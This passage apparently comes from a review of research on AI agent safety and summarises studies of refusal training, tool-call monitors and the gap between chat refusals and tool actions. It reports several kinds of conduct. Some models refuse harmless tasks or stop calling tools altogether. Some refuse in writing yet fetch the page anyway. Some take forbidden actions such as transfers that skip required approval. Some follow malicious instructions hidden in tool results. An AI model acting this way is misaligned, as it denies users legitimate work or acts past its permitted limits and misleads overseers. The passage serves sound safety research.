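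On the second benchmark, by contrast, the version without checks completed 94% of harmless tasks, compared with 84% for the version with checks. The version without checks also followed malicious instructions hidden in tool results less often (24% of cases versus 33%), although removing the checks made such attacks more successful according to the paper's summary. The paper gives no measure of the spread between training runs for any figure, so the ablation is only suggestive.

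### When refusal training stops tool use

Nawal and colleagues asked in October whether training a model to refuse in writing also changes its decision to call a tool. They trained seven models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals and 80 ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers. None of these examples contained a tool call. They tested each model on 296 harmful requests that named a web page, and on harmless requests to summarise the same pages. Before training, every model fetched the page for at least 95% of the harmless requests.

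| Model | Harmful requests that led to a call, before → after | Harmless requests that led to a call, after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70% → 51% | 99% |
| Hermes-3-8B | 85% → 30% | 95% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 90% → 28% | 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64% → 28% | 81% |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 44% → 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 8% → 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70% → 99% | 100% |

Three models became safer and still made 95% to 99% of the harmless calls. Llama-3.2-3B stopped making about a fifth of them. Granite and Mistral-7B stopped calling the tool altogether, so their perfect record on harmful calls is little evidence of safety. Qwen2.5-7B failed differently, producing repeated tool-call tokens.

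Nawal and colleagues treat the last three as failures of the training recipe and leave them out of their comparison. That makes sense for their question, but a developer who used the recipe would have ended up with two useless agents out of seven. The training data contained no tool calls, so these two models may have learned to answer everything in text without overestimating danger.

The researchers call the experiment a pilot. They trained each model once, using one recipe and one random seed, so another run might have ruined different models.

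Missed calls add up over a long task. If a task needs ten calls and the model makes each one independently with the measured probability, the three successful models would complete all ten between 59% and 90% of the time, and Llama-3.2-3B 12% of the time. The requests were harmless, but Nawal and colleagues chose pages that would be useful to someone with a harmful aim. The models might hesitate less over ordinary pages, and some people would consider it reasonable to decline to summarise the worst of the chosen ones.

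The study also shows that a monitor can learn to treat a topic as a sign of danger. Nawal and colleagues trained a monitor to tell harmful calls from calls on neutral topics. It then flagged 91% to 100% of harmless requests on the harmful topics, such as requests for protective or educational information. After they added such requests to its training, it caught at least 98% of harmful calls and flagged 5% of harmless ones. More varied examples can also help chat models that react to single words. But a 5% false-alarm rate would still interrupt 92% of 50-step tasks if errors were independent and every alarm ended the task.

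### Refusing in words and acting anyway

A model's written refusals don't reliably predict its actions. Nawal and colleagues found that in 33.6% of the harmful calls their models made before refusal training, the model refused in writing but fetched the page in the same turn.

In *Behavior Beyond Text* (October 2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues measured the gap between what five models refuse in chat and what they do with tools. They posed matching requests in both settings, using 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, and applied fixed rules to detect forbidden actions, such as a transfer that skips a required approval. In chat, the models refused between 44% and 76% of the harmful requests. With tools, they took a forbidden action on between 10% and 52% of the requests they had refused in chat. Qwen3-14B had the widest gap, although it refused 75% of harmful requests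 in chat.

A model can therefore be too cautious in chat and not cautious enough when using tools. The five models in this study made only the second error, since they refused at most 1% of the harmless chat prompts. A single model can also make both errors when using tools. Before any extra training, Qwen2.5-7B refused 13% of the harmless tasks in tests by Agarwal and colleagues and fetched the page for 70% of the harmful requests in tests by Nawal and colleagues.

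In the study by Gupta and colleagues, Command R 7B made few unsafe tool calls because it rarely called tools. It looked safest because it called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama-3.1-70B.

Gupta and colleagues also tried to make the models more cautious by strengthening an internal signal associated with refusal. A small increase in Mistral-7B cut the rate of unsafe calls from 27% to 17% without reducing harmless tool use. But in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-70B, an increase large enough to prevent nearly all unsafe calls also removed 87% to 90% of the harmless ones. The signal mainly controlled whether a model called tools at all. Whenever a model still called tools on more than a tenth of the harmful prompts, over half of those calls were unsafe.
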